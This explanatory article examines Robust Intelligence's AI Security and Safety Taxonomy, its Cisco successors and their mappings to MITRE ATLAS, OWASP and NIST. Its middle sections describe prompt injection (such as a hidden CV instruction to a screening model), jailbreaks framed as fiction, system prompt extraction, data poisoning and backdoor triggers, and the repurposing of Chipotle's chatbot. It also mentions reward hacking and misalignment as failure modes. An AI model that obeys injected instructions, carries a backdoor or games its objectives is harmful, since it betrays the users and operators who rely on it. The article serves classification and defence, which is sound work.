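# Robust Intelligence's AI Security and Safety Taxonomy

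## Where the taxonomy came from and how it separates security from safety

The AI Security and Safety Taxonomy catalogues what can go wrong with applications that run on AI models. Its entries range from deliberate attacks, such as poisoning a model's training data, to harmful behaviour that needs no attacker, such as confidently stating falsehoods. Robust Intelligence, an American company that tested and protected AI models, compiled it for people who work in AI or cybersecurity. Cisco, the maker of networking equipment, bought the company in 2024, republished the taxonomy in January 2025 and replaced it that December with a much larger framework.

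### The company and the standards around it

Robust Intelligence sold software to test AI applications before release and protect them afterwards. Its validation product tested a model with inputs that might bring out unsafe or insecure behaviour. According to *AI Application Security*, the company's explainer for customers, this required only the ability to send the model queries. Its "AI Firewall" blocked malicious requests before they reached the model and unsafe responses before they reached users. The company argued for a filter on the grounds that developers cannot patch a model's weaknesses as they patch ordinary software. Its customers included JPMorgan Chase, IBM, the US Department of Defense and Cisco, which was also an investor. Cisco (2024) announced in August 2024 that it would buy the company. A later update to the announcement says the purchase was completed on 24 September,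 though Cisco elsewhere dates it to October.

A risk taxonomy names and classifies kinds of failure, so that people who test, defend, buy or regulate AI systems can tell whether they are talking about the same thing. Hyrum Anderson, Robust Intelligence's chief technology officer, said in a company post that taxonomies serve "to organize our understanding of attack methods, capabilities, and objectives". An engineer can also check a system against the list before release, and an incident team can file a failure under a category and look up the usual defence. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) reports that Microsoft used one such list to help change its development process, requiring engineers to work out the threats to a machine learning system before deploying it.

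*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collected dozens of AI risk taxonomies and found that even a shared word such as "privacy" can mean different things in different taxonomies. New taxonomies therefore often include a mapping, which states which of their entries correspond to entries in another taxonomy. Four public documents are relevant to Robust Intelligence's taxonomy.

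MITRE, an American non-profit research organization, keeps ATLAS, a public catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. Techniques have identifiers, such as AML.T0051 for prompt injection (input that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its own). ATLAS complements ATT&CK, MITRE's broader catalogue of cyberattacks. By mid-2026 ATLAS held 170 techniques and 57 case studies, according to the training company EC-Council.

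The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks the main security risks in software that relies on large language models (LLMs) and gives each a code, such as LLM01. Practitioners write it for the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that prompt injection is still first in the third edition, which came out in August 2026.

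The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, AI 100-2, which sorts attacks by type of model, life-cycle stage, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. On 9 November 2026, NIST released a draft successor that focuses on agents (AI systems that act with little human oversight) and invited comments until 18 December (NIST, 2026).

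NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is voluntary guidance for organizations. It divides the handling of AI risk into four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage) and does not catalogue attacks.

Robust Intelligence contributed to three of these four. Its role in the NIST attack taxonomy is the best documented. Robust Intelligence says it co-authored the report with Northeastern University, and on 9 January 2024 it announced the first edition to cover generative AI. Cisco says that after the purchase, Robust Intelligence staff also worked on the 2025 edition, this time with the UK AI Security Institute. The evidence for the other two is mostly the company's own statements. In February 2024, when it joined a US government consortium on AI safety, Robust Intelligence (2024) described itself as a founding member of ATLAS and a regular contributor to OWASP's lists. It certainly worked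 with MITRE on the AI Risk Database, a tool for checking publicly available models for risks, and an August 2023 release on Business Wire covered that partnership.

### From fourteen entries to a framework

It is uncertain when the taxonomy was first published. The archive of Robust Intelligence's *The AI Security blog* runs from August 2021 to September 2024 and includes funding news, product updates and monthly threat roundups, but no post launching a taxonomy. What looks like the earliest version, Robust Intelligence's *AI Security Risks*, is also undated, but its OWASP codes narrow the range. It lists training data poisoning as LLM03 and sensitive information disclosure as LLM06, matching OWASP's first list, from 2023. Disclosure became LLM02 in the next edition, which was released on 17 November 2024 according to TrustThink's *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025* (2025), a directory entry.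 The company therefore probably wrote the page between the second half of 2023 and the autumn of 2024. "The 2024 page" is a fair name for it, though late 2023 remains possible.

The 2024 page lists 14 entries under the heading "Top AI Security and Safety Risks". Each has a short definition and a suggested defence, and nearly all have at least one ATLAS or OWASP code. A second, undated page, Robust Intelligence's *AI Security and Safety Taxonomy*, defines security and safety and has the name that the taxonomy kept. It is presumably the later page, since Cisco reused its opening almost word for word.

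Cisco's edition, the *AI Security and Safety Taxonomy*, followed in January 2025 under AI Defense, the product built on Robust Intelligence's technology. It was a table of nine threats divided into 37 subcategories. In December 2025, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) replaced it in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* with a framework of 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques, plus 25 categories of harmful content. Cisco's *Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework* is now at the web address where the table used to be. Version 2 followed in September 2026 with Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk*, and its largest addition covers agents that go off course without anyone causing them to.

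### Two tests for one boundary

On the taxonomy's page, Robust Intelligence defines AI security as "protecting sensitive data and computing resources from unauthorized access or attack" and AI safety as "preventing harms caused by unintended consequences of an AI application by its designer". In the safety definition, "by its designer" must modify "unintended", so the harms are those the designer did not intend. In its explainer, Robust Intelligence adds that security concerns "the intentional failure modes of an AI application caused by an adversary", while safety "often deals with unintentional outcomes or abuse".

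There are two different tests here. For security, what counts is whether an adversary acted. For safety, what counts is whether the designer intended the outcome. If the tests were opposites they would put every failure in exactly one box, but they are not opposites. Designers hardly ever want an attack on their product to succeed, so nearly every successful attack is an unintended consequence as well. The two come apart cleanly only when there is no adversary. (Harm that the designer did intend, as when a developer builds a bot to spread propaganda, fits neither definition unless one counts the developer as the adversary.)

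A user who deliberately coaxes a customer service chatbot into writing hate speech, against the operator's wishes, is carrying out an attack, which is a matter of security. It is also a matter of safety, because the designer never wanted hate speech and the explainer lists both toxic output and abuse of the application under safety. The words "unauthorized access" do not help much here, because the user only typed into a box that was open to everyone. This is common with AI systems. Siva Kumar and colleagues list eleven kinds of deliberate attack on machine learning, and they count seven that involve no breach of access or authorization in the traditional sense. Cisco's January 2025 table in effect splits the event in two, with prompt injection as a security risk and hate speech as a safety risk. This works if whoever files the incident knows whether to record the method or the result.

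A model that gives out someone's personal data unprompted could be classed as either a safety or a security failure. Both tests point to safety, because no adversary acted and the designer did not intend the leak. But the definition of security starts with protecting sensitive data against unauthorized access, and a stranger who reads another person's medical history in a chat window has gained unauthorized access to it.

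Robust Intelligence did not separate security from safety consistently. In the explainer, it put "Information Leaks" and "Training Data Extraction" under safety, but "Privacy Attacks" and "Sensitive Information Disclosure" under security. Training data extraction fits poorly under safety because somebody normally has to set out to do it. On the 2024 page, the company defines a privacy attack as any attack that aims to get sensitive information out of a model or its data. By that definition, training data extraction is a privacy attack.

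Cisco dealt with this by adding more types. The January 2025 table has 17 subcategories under "Security", 12 under "Safety", five under "Privacy" and three under "Relevancy", which covers output that is false, off topic or outside the application's purpose. Its definition of sensitive information disclosure includes data that a model reveals "either inadvertently or through manipulation", so it no longer matters for leaks whether an adversary acted.

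Other writers use a single test, which is whether the setting is adversarial. Vassilev (2024), in *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, a talk on NIST's work, divided AI risks into inherent ones, such as bias and hallucination, and adversarial ones, and left the inherent risks to other standards. Eric Rescorla draws much the same line in a July 2026 draft on the site Educated Guesswork, which treats a system's misbehavior as a safety problem in a non-adversarial setting and a security problem in an adversarial one. This test puts the hate speech example under security and the leak under safety. However, identical hate speech changes category depending on whether the user was trying to provoke it, even though the harm to a person who reads it may be the same. Misuse in general is hard to classify, and *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, a June 2025 paper, gives it as an example of how the two fields are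 entangled.

Robust Intelligence could work with a loose boundary between security and safety because it sold the same filter, the AI Firewall, for both. The 2024 page lists the AI Firewall among the suggested defences for 11 of the 14 entries, including prompt injection and hallucination. A standards body that has to decide which committee handles a problem would need a clearer boundary.

### The claim to be first

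Robust Intelligence introduced its taxonomy as "the first AI threat taxonomy that combines security and safety risks", and Cisco kept that sentence in January 2025. The original has no firm date, so it is hard to tell whether some rival taxonomies came before or after it.

Two of the counterexamples date from the summer of 2024. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, from June, puts security risks and content safety risks in one hierarchy of 314 categories, drawn from eight government policies and 16 company policies. Its security categories mainly concern people who use a model against other systems, for instance to write malware, rather than attacks on the model itself, so it is a weaker counterexample than it first appears. The repository that Slattery and colleagues released in August is a stronger one. It has a category for attacks on AI systems beside others for toxic content,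 false information and system failures. It also codes risks as intentional or unintentional, which is roughly how the company distinguishes security from safety. Both works may be later than the 2024 page, but they were out by the time Cisco repeated the claim.

NIST's January 2024 report, which Robust Intelligence co-authored, is a partial precedent. NIST had earlier sorted attacks by whether they aimed to make a system unavailable, corrupt its output, or extract private information. For generative AI, the report added a fourth goal, "abuse" (called "misuse" in the 2025 edition), in which an adversary uses a model to produce harmful content or help with cyberattacks. This brought harmful output into a security taxonomy, but only where an adversary wants that output, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that invents facts for an honest user.

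Also in January 2024, Cui, Wang and colleagues published *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems*, which lists 12 risks and 44 subtopics under the joint heading of safety and security. They include prompt injection, jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards), flaws in software tools, and toxic and untruthful output. Its scope is very close to that of Robust Intelligence's taxonomy, and it may well have come first.

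The 2019 work by Siva Kumar and colleagues, who were at Microsoft and Harvard, contradicts Robust Intelligence's claim as worded. Their list has eleven intentional failures, which an active adversary causes, and six unintentional ones, such as reward hacking, where a system earns its score in a way its designers did not want. They acknowledged earlier lists of each kind and presented theirs as one that "brings the two separate failure modes together in one place". The company's later explainer uses similar wording, including "intentional failure modes" and an adversary. The 2019 work came about four years before there was an OWASP list for LLMs to which anyone could map an entry, so it predates the 2024 page on any plausible dating of that page.

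A narrower claim, that the taxonomy was the first to combine security and safety for generative AI with codes from the security standards attached, would be harder to refute. The company's page is about generative AI, whereas the 2019 list deals largely with classifiers and with systems that learn by trial and error. Cui and colleagues would still be a serious rival for everything except the codes. Cisco has since weakened its original claim, and in the December 2025 report Chang and colleagues write only that "many existing frameworks" treat attacks and harmful content as separate concerns.

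## The risk categories and the cases that blur them

Each entry on the 2024 page has the same parts. The one for indirect prompt injection starts with a tag that marks it as a "production" risk, meaning one that arises once an application is in use. (Training data poisoning is a "development" risk.) A two-sentence definition then explains that an adversary who controls a document, website or database record that the model reads can use it to make the model expose data or pass on, say, a phishing link. The entry suggests filtering inputs and outputs and sanitizing data sources as mitigation, and ends with the matching ATLAS and OWASP codes. The entries don't cover how likely each risk is, how much damage it could do or how well the mitigation works, so the page is little help in deciding which of the 14 risks to tackle first.

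In 12 of the 14 mitigations, Robust Intelligence recommends one of its own products, either AI Firewall or, in one case, its testing product AI Validation. The page was therefore partly an advertisement, although the generic advice beside the product name, usually "input / output filtering", applies equally to a competitor's filter. Filtering suits some entries better than others. A filter can block a credit card number in a model's output, but it cannot repair a model that learned from corrupted data, so somebody has to examine the data or the model. Robust Intelligence's *Four ways AI application security differs from traditional application security* (2024) assigns this work to testing, in which engineers check datasets and model files for poisoned data and backdoors, then run simulated attacks on the application.

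### The 14 entries

The entries are easiest to follow in five groups, though the page itself does not arrange them this way.

Direct prompt injection, indirect prompt injection and jailbreaks all manipulate a model through text. They work because a language model receives its developer's instructions and everyone else's words through the same channel. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of NIST's attack taxonomy at the time of its publication, compares this to the flaw that lets attackers insert database commands into a web form. In a direct injection, the user types the overriding instruction. In an indirect injection, the instruction is in something the model reads, such as a hidden line in a CV that tells a screening model to rate the candidate highly. A jailbreak targets the model's safeguards, for instance by presenting a forbidden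 request as fiction.

Four entries deal with the theft or leakage of data and models. Meta prompt extraction gets a model to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions from its developer, which may contain business secrets. "Privacy attack" covers several techniques. In model extraction, the attacker sends many queries and uses the answers to build a working copy of the model. In membership inference, the attacker finds out whether a particular record was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients' records, confirming that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. The other two entries are exfiltration, which means getting data out of a system, and sensitive information disclosure. The definition of disclosure covers "any instance" where a vulnerability in the application exposes confidential data, so most successful data thefts in this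 group also count as disclosure.

Training data poisoning and model backdoors corrupt what the model has learned. An attacker may not need to break into anything to do this, because developers gather training data from all over the web. Some public datasets are lists of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a hidden trigger, such as a certain word or pattern, and then does what the attacker wants.

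Denial of service and cost harvesting both use up resources. In a denial of service, the attacker sends a model so many requests, or requests that need so much computing, that other people cannot use it. Cost harvesting can leave the service running while it raises the operator's bill. The page's example is a user getting a chatbot to write Python code.

The remaining three categories, toxicity, hallucination and misalignment, don't need an attacker. A chatbot hallucinates, for example, when a lawyer asks it for precedents and it invents a convincing case. Misalignment is the broadest of the three because it can mean almost any behaviour the designers didn't want.

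### Nine threats and four risk types

In Robust Intelligence's January 2025 table, each of the 37 subcategories has a definition and one of four risk types, and most have standards codes.

| Threat | Subcategories | Risk type |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy attacks | Sensitive information disclosure; exfiltration from ML application; IP theft; model theft; meta prompt extraction | Privacy |
| Supply chain attacks | Infrastructure compromise; model compromise; training data poisoning; targeted poisoning | Security |
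| Prompt injection | Prompt injection; indirect prompt injection | Security |
| Insecure tool design | SQL injection; command execution; cross-site scripting | Security |
| Adversarial content | Model vulnerabilities | Security |
| Denial of service | Model denial of service; application denial of service | Security |
| Cybersecurity and hacking | Data exfiltration; code detection; insecure output handling; malicious software; social engineering | Security |
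| Safety harms and toxicity | Hate speech; harassment; profanity; sexual content and exploitation; social division and polarization; self-harm; disinformation; environmental harm; violence; non-violent crime; scams and deception; financial harm | Safety |
| Relevancy | Off-topic; cost harvesting / repurposing; hallucinations | Relevancy |

All subcategories of a threat have the same risk type. The compilers seem to have labelled the nine threats and then applied each label to all of that threat's subcategories. If so, they didn't check the 37 subcategories individually against the company's definitions of security and safety, which would explain some of the odd placements.

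Toxicity grew from one entry into 12, which mix properties of text, such as profanity, with things that happen to people, such as self-harm and financial harm. The table defines self-harm as "deliberate injury to oneself" without specifying the model's part in it, so a tester has to guess whether the category covers encouraging self-harm, describing it, or responding badly to someone who mentions it.

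Insecure tool design, a new entry, concerns models that can operate other software, such as a database or a command line. For example, a customer might word a question about an order so that a shop's assistant writes a database query that returns everyone's orders. Infrastructure compromise and social engineering also gained their own rows.

Jailbreaks, model backdoors and misalignment no longer have their own entries in the table. The definition of prompt injection now covers jailbreaks, since it includes getting past a model's guardrails. Backdoors appear as one possible result of poisoning. Misalignment has no obvious replacement, though the description of relevancy mentions "unintended or unexpected outcomes". The table also doesn't name membership inference, which the 2024 page had described under privacy attacks. Cisco kept using most of these terms elsewhere. The version of Robust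 Intelligence's explainer on Cisco's site still lists jailbreaks and backdoors as security vulnerabilities, and Cisco (2025) included misalignment and model backdoors on a conference slide about AI risks. The changes were probably meant to tidy the taxonomy, rather than to suggest that these risks had become less important.

Some rows seem to come from a product's settings. "Code Detection" is the name of a defence, and its definition begins "Aims to prevent software code". The definition of the prompt injection subcategory begins the same way. Yet the table has no column for mitigations, which the page's subtitle still mentions.

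Relevancy was the least settled of the four types. *Cisco AI Defense*, a product director's slides from November 2025 (Schwartz, 2025), sorted the product's guardrails under security, privacy and safety, with no relevancy category. Robust Intelligence had also used a different scheme to sell its software. Its *Protect your AI applications with AI Firewall* refers to a "proprietary taxonomy" of hundreds of threats and sorts them into failures of abuse, privacy, integrity and availability. The public taxonomy was thus much smaller than the private one, and the two sometimes classify the same problem differently.

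### Poisoned data and backdoors

In 2017, researchers added a small patch to some of the images used to train a classifier and changed the labels on those images. The classifier learned to put any picture with the patch into the category the researchers had chosen. This attack matches two entries on the 2024 page because the researchers used training data poisoning to create a model backdoor. Robust Intelligence made the same connection when it advertised its research: "Poisoning 0.01% of data used by large models led to backdoors".

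Data poisoning and backdoors need separate entries because each can occur without the other. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early attack on spam filters in which researchers filled spam messages in the training data with words common in legitimate email. This made the filter block more legitimate email, without any hidden trigger. A backdoor can come in a ready-made model that the supplier has tampered with, even if the buyer's own data is clean.

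One way to settle the label is to classify an attack by what the attacker controlled. NIST's taxonomy uses this criterion alongside the attacker's goal. An attack is data poisoning if the attacker controlled the training data and model poisoning if the attacker controlled the model itself, while "backdoor" describes the result. Vassilev and colleagues therefore call the 2017 attack "backdoor poisoning" and treat it as a type of poisoning.

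The 2024 page has no such rule. It mentions backdoor triggers as a possible result of poisoning, but gives no guidance on which entry to use. The January 2025 table comes close to the NIST approach without stating it. It no longer has a backdoor row, so a backdoor goes under either training data poisoning or model compromise, depending on what the attacker tampered with. This distinction is useful for prevention, since cleaning a dataset doesn't protect against a bad model downloaded from elsewhere. It is less useful to an incident team that has just found a backdoor and doesn't yet know how it got there. The team can file it under the parent threat, supply chain attacks, until it finds out.

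### A support chatbot that writes code

Wright (2026), in *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?*, reported that developers had found that Pepper, the restaurant chain Chipotle's ordering chatbot, would answer programming questions and write Python. According to Wright, one developer worked out how to let other software use the chatbot, and another, Rob Dezendorf, connected it to an open-source coding tool, after which Chipotle fixed the problem. The timing is unclear, because CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026), dated 24 March, already describes the problem as fixed. A lawyer told Wright that no hacking was involved and compared using the chatbot for coding to taking too many free cheese samples at Costco.

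Robust Intelligence's documents classify cost harvesting and repurposing in four different ways. The company's explainer defines safety to include "repurposes of the AI application for abuse", but lists cost harvesting as a security vulnerability. Its platform page counts increased computational cost as an availability failure. The January 2025 table lists "Cost Harvesting / Repurposing" as a relevancy risk, presumably because the repurposed use is unrelated to the application's purpose. However, the definition is about "threat actors" who use a model in unintended ways and raise the cost of running it, which sounds much more like security. The table's off-topic row already covers irrelevance, including when somebody has manipulated the model into changing the subject.

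MITRE makes a clearer distinction, based on the user's purpose. In *Cost Harvesting*, the adversary wants to drive up the victim's costs, while someone who takes computing power for their own use is committing resource hijacking. By this rule the Chipotle case is hijacking, because the developers wanted free code and any cost to the company was a side effect. It would have been cost harvesting if a rival had sent Pepper thousands of programming questions to inflate the bill.

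The January 2025 table includes MITRE's code for cost harvesting but does not adopt that distinction. The entry's title joins the two ideas with a slash, and its definition requires only that costs go up, whether or not anyone wanted them to. Yafit Lev-Aritz, a law professor, told Wright that the activity in the Chipotle case did not meaningfully affect the company's costs. If she is right, the case does not meet even this definition and is only an example of a chatbot going off topic. The table sets no minimum for the cost increase.

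### Hallucination and disinformation

Suppose a chatbot falsely says, "Polling stations close at noon today." This is a hallucination if the model made it up in answer to a voter's honest question, and disinformation if a campaigner requested it to keep people from voting. The January 2025 table lists hallucination as a relevancy risk and disinformation as a safety risk, although the sentence is the same and a voter who believes it misses the election in both cases. The company's other scheme also separates them, putting hallucination under integrity and disinformation under abuse.

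Robust Intelligence defines disinformation as "false information which is intended to mislead", while its definition of hallucination does not mention intent. Intent therefore separates the two categories, but the taxonomy leaves open whose intent counts. It is often the user's, but an attacker might also plant a false poll closing time on a web page that the chatbot consults. Neither the voter nor the chatbot's operator then intends to deceive anyone, and to them the answer looks exactly like a hallucination. The sensible reading is that the answer is disinformation if anyone who contributed to it meant to deceive.

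Vassilev's division between inherent and adversarial risks gives the same result, but it doesn't support the table's risk types. If intent separates safety from security, disinformation looks like a security problem, and *AI Safety vs. AI Security* does count deliberate misuse among security threats. The table puts disinformation under safety, with profanity and self-harm, because its labels are based on the kind of harm.

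Slattery and colleagues avoid the difficulty by recording intent separately from the subject of the risk. Under such a scheme, an investigator could file the sentence as false information immediately and add the intent later if it became known. That would suit a product like AI Firewall, which monitors a model's inputs and outputs. A request for a fake election notice is a clue to the user's intent, but a novelist might make the same request.

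## How the entries were matched to MITRE ATLAS, OWASP and NIST

Robust Intelligence printed ATLAS and OWASP codes beside most of its entries without explaining what a code meant. This is a problem because the catalogues list different kinds of things. ATLAS lists what attackers do, and MITRE (2023) draws its entries from real attacks and realistic demonstrations. OWASP lists the risks of an application, some of which need no attacker. NIST's attack taxonomy groups attacks by the damage they do, such as harm to a system's availability or the privacy of its data. The four functions of the AI RMF are tasks for an organization.

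If a chatbot reveals a customer's address, OWASP's code for sensitive information disclosure describes the event, its code for prompt injection describes one possible cause, and ATLAS's code for harm to users describes the result. A compiler could justify putting any of these codes beside the entry, so a reader would have to guess whether the code refers to the event, a cause or a result.

Other compilers specify how matched entries are related. Under NIST's glossary entry *Relationship*, one item can be a subset or superset of another, equal to it, overlapping with it or unrelated to it. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), an auditing firm's catalogue, labels each mapping as exact, close, broad, narrow or related. It rates its entry on leaks of personal data as an exact match for the equivalent in Slattery and colleagues' repository, but only a narrow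 match for the EU AI Act's provision on confidentiality attacks. Cisco also specified the relationship when it linked its new framework to AIUC-1, a set of requirements for AI agents. It named three requirements, including real-time input filtering, that mitigate direct prompt injection.

### The closest matches

The 2024 page lists indirect prompt injection under the ATLAS code AML.T0051.001, "LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect", which is the same attack. It also lists the OWASP code LLM01, which covers prompt injection in general. An engineer can use both codes to find how other people describe the attack and defend against it.

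Training data poisoning fits AML.T0020, "Poison Training Data", equally well. But the January 2025 table lists the same code for targeted poisoning, in which the attacker wants particular wrong outputs, so recording incidents by ATLAS code alone doesn't distinguish the two.

The match for meta prompt extraction improved between the two versions. On the 2024 page, it has no OWASP code, and its ATLAS code is the one for direct prompt injection, which is only a method of extracting a system prompt. By January 2025, Robust Intelligence had matched it to AML.T0056, "LLM Meta Prompt Extraction", and to OWASP's new entry for system prompt leakage. Both describe the same event as the taxonomy's entry.

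The ATLAS mapping for model theft changed from the attack method to the resulting loss. The 2024 page, which covers model theft under privacy attacks, cites the ATLAS code for extracting a model. The January 2025 table cites AML.T0048.004, the code for intellectual property theft. A defender who looks up the newer code will learn what is at stake but not how the theft is carried out.

### Safety harms with attack codes

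All 12 safety harms in the January 2025 table, from profanity to violence, have the OWASP code for prompt injection, LLM01, and so do malicious software and social engineering. The code appears in 16 of the 37 rows, but only two of those rows are about prompt injection. The ATLAS codes for the 12 harms all come from one family, AML.T0048 External Harms, which has branches for financial, reputational, societal and user harm.

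Suppose a customer asks a shop's AI assistant where her parcel is, and it calls her an idiot. The closest entry in the taxonomy is harassment, but its mapping to prompt injection doesn't fit, because she typed nothing that could override the assistant's instructions and it read no hostile document. The ATLAS codes don't fit either, because nobody attacked the assistant. MITRE's *External Harms* covers adversaries who "abuse their access to a victim system", and *User Harm* covers "victims of the attack". The mapping holds only in the sense that an attacker could also have made the assistant insult her. In the December 2025 report, Chang and colleagues accept that harmful outputs are "not necessarily the result of adversarial attacks".

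A tester can still take the codes as a suggestion to try provoking hate speech through prompt injection. But a company that counted its incidents by OWASP code would wrongly record the insult as a prompt injection. It might then buy a detector for malicious prompts, which would not flag a question about a parcel. A filter on the assistant's output might have caught the insult.

Some choices of ATLAS branch are also odd. "Social division and polarization" is coded as reputational harm, which MITRE's *Reputational Harm* defines as a loss of public trust in organizations. The code for societal harm was available and seems the obvious choice. Profanity is coded as reputational and user harm, although the example in MITRE's *Societal Harm* is children's exposure to vulgar content. Perhaps the compilers were thinking of the company that runs the model in these rows, and of the public in others,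 such as disinformation.

Robust Intelligence left some cells empty. Cross-site scripting, model vulnerabilities, application denial of service and code detection have no ATLAS code. Model vulnerabilities and data exfiltration have no OWASP code. Some of these blanks are sensible. Flooding an ordinary web application with requests is not an attack on AI, so it belongs in ATT&CK if anywhere. "Model vulnerabilities" is so broad that nearly any code would fit it. A blank is more useful than a stretched match because the reader then knows to look elsewhere.

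The missing OWASP code for "data exfiltration" is harder to explain, since "exfiltration from ML application" has the code for sensitive information disclosure. Data exfiltration is listed under cybersecurity and hacking, so the compilers may have meant a model that helps someone steal data from another system. If so, one of the entry's ATLAS codes is wrong, because that code covers extracting data through the model's own query interface.

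### Codes that changed

OWASP's codes are positions in a ranking, so a new edition can give an old number to a different risk. When sensitive information disclosure moved from LLM06 to LLM02, LLM06 became the code for excessive agency (a model having more power to act than it should). LLM03 changed from training data poisoning to supply chain risks. Anyone who checks the 2024 page against the 2025 list will therefore look up the wrong entries, unless they notice that the page's codes have no year.

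The 2024 taxonomy matched hallucination to OWASP's LLM01, prompt injection, but the match was later changed to LLM09:2025, misinformation. LLM01 means prompt injection in both editions of the OWASP list, so the category changed as well as the number. Prompt injection is at best a possible cause of hallucination, since a model can invent a court case without it. Misinformation accurately describes the result, whether or not there is an attacker.

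In the January 2025 table, Robust Intelligence helpfully added the year to most OWASP codes but mistyped codes in nine rows. Seven have the letter O instead of a zero, as in "LLMO2", and two have a colon instead of the full stop in AML.T0020. A person will hardly notice, but a program that searches for the exact code will miss those rows.

Prompt injection has been first in all three OWASP editions, so LLM01 remains safe to use without a year. The other codes need one.

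ATLAS numbers identify techniques rather than rank them, and they have changed less than the techniques' names. According to its *Updates* (2025), MITRE renamed AML.T0053 from "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation" in September 2025. The current definition, in MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Invocation*, covers adversaries who use an agent's access to tools for their own ends. Three rows of the January 2025 table have this code. It still suits SQL injection and command execution, which both misuse a connected tool, but it suits insecure output handling less well, because that is a developer's failure to check the model's output.

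The same ATLAS release added a third type of prompt injection, "Triggered", to the direct and indirect types that Robust Intelligence had used. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE has since begun updating ATLAS every month. A table of codes on a company's website will fall behind these updates unless someone is assigned to maintain it. Galdon Clavell and colleagues reduce this problem in their own catalogue by redirecting retired identifiers to their replacements, and they record which version each audit used.

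### What happened to the NIST mapping

According to its introduction, the January 2025 table maps entries to standards that the company helped develop "alongside NIST, MITRE ATLAS, and OWASP". The table has columns for OWASP and ATLAS, but none for NIST. The 2024 page has no NIST codes either.

The table has no column of NIST identifiers because NIST's attack taxonomy had no index of codes until its March 2025 edition, two months after the table came out. In January, Robust Intelligence could have cited NIST's attack classes only by name. Cisco, whose staff worked on the March edition, described the index as a major addition that would make it easier for other documents to refer to NIST's categories.

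Chang's February 2026 slides, *AI Security at Cisco and Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework*, list ten kinds of threat to model files with their matches in OWASP, ATLAS and NIST's attack taxonomy. Four of the ten have "N/A" in place of a NIST code.

Knowledge base poisoning is matched to NISTAML.024, targeted poisoning. The code fits if an attacker corrupts a model's training data to produce a particular wrong answer. It fits less well if the application only looks things up in the knowledge base when it answers a question, because the attacker has not touched the model's training. Chang seems to include both cases, since the row also has an ATLAS code for poisoning a source that a model retrieves information from.

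One of the four blanks looks like a missed match. Weight reconstruction, in which an attacker rebuilds a model's internal parameters, has no NIST code, although the slide lists it under "Model Extraction" and NIST has a class with that name, NISTAML.031. Vassilev and colleagues list that class only in the part of their index on predictive AI, such as image classifiers. All the NIST codes on the slides appear in the part on generative AI, so whoever compiled the rows may have searched only that part.

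The entry for malicious packages has a more serious problem. In this attack, somebody plants harmful code in a software package that developers install to run their models. Chang maps it to LLM05:2025, improper output handling, which concerns applications that pass a model's output to other software without checking it. That is a different failure, because a malicious package can do damage before the model produces any output. The row's two ATLAS codes are for supply chain compromise and plugin compromise, and a closely related row, on replacing a legitimate package with a malicious one, has OWASP's supply chain code, LLM03:2025.

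This is probably because someone kept the number from OWASP's first list, where LLM05 was the code for supply chain vulnerabilities, and attached the 2025 title to it. Other parts of the slides also mix editions. LLM05:2025 appears under an older title, "Insecure Output Handling", and AML.T0053 is still called "LLM Plugin Compromise", five months after MITRE renamed it. One of the codes for agent risks is AAI014, which cannot come from a list of ten, so Cisco presumably used a longer OWASP draft.

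NIST's attack taxonomy leaves out failures that happen without an adversary, so it could not have solved the problem of the insulted customer. Even its class for misaligned outputs, NISTAML.027, covers them only when someone attacks the system to produce them.

The connection to the AI RMF is much looser. Chang and colleagues say in one bullet point that their objectives and techniques align with Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, but they provide no table of matches. Such a table would probably add little, because nearly every risk in the taxonomy belongs under all four functions. For example, a company that worries about prompt injection has to identify where it could happen (Map), test for it (Measure), decide what to do about it (Manage) and put somebody in charge (Govern).

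### Cisco's ratings of the other catalogues

In their December 2025 report, Chang and colleagues also compared their framework with the catalogues they had mapped it to. In that comparison, "Industry" means guidelines from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google.

| Catalogue | Content safety | AI security | Life cycle | Agents and tools | Images and sound | Supply chain | Unified integration |
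|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | No | Yes | Partial | No | No | Partial | No |
| NIST attack taxonomy | Partial | Partial | Yes | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| OWASP | No | Yes | Partial | Partial | No | Partial | No |
| Industry | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | No |
| Cisco | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Cisco chose the seven dimensions of the comparison and gave its own framework the top rating on all of them. Four of the dimensions closely follow the framework's design principles: combining attacks with content harms, covering the whole life cycle, covering systems of several agents, and covering images and sound as well as text. The report explains the ratings in an appendix but sets no threshold for "Yes" or "Partial", so another assessor could not expect to reach the same ratings.

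The appendix does not always support the ratings. It describes OWASP's coverage of content safety as "limited", which sounds like "Partial", but the table's rating is "No". OWASP's 2025 list has an entry for misinformation, so "Partial" is the better rating.

The "No" rating for ATLAS on content safety is defensible because ATLAS catalogues attackers' behaviour, but it fits poorly with the January 2025 table, which gives every safety harm an ATLAS code. The rating is wrong if those codes meant that ATLAS covered the harms. If they meant only that an attack could lead to the harms, the rating can stand, but then the earlier table made the match look much closer than it was.

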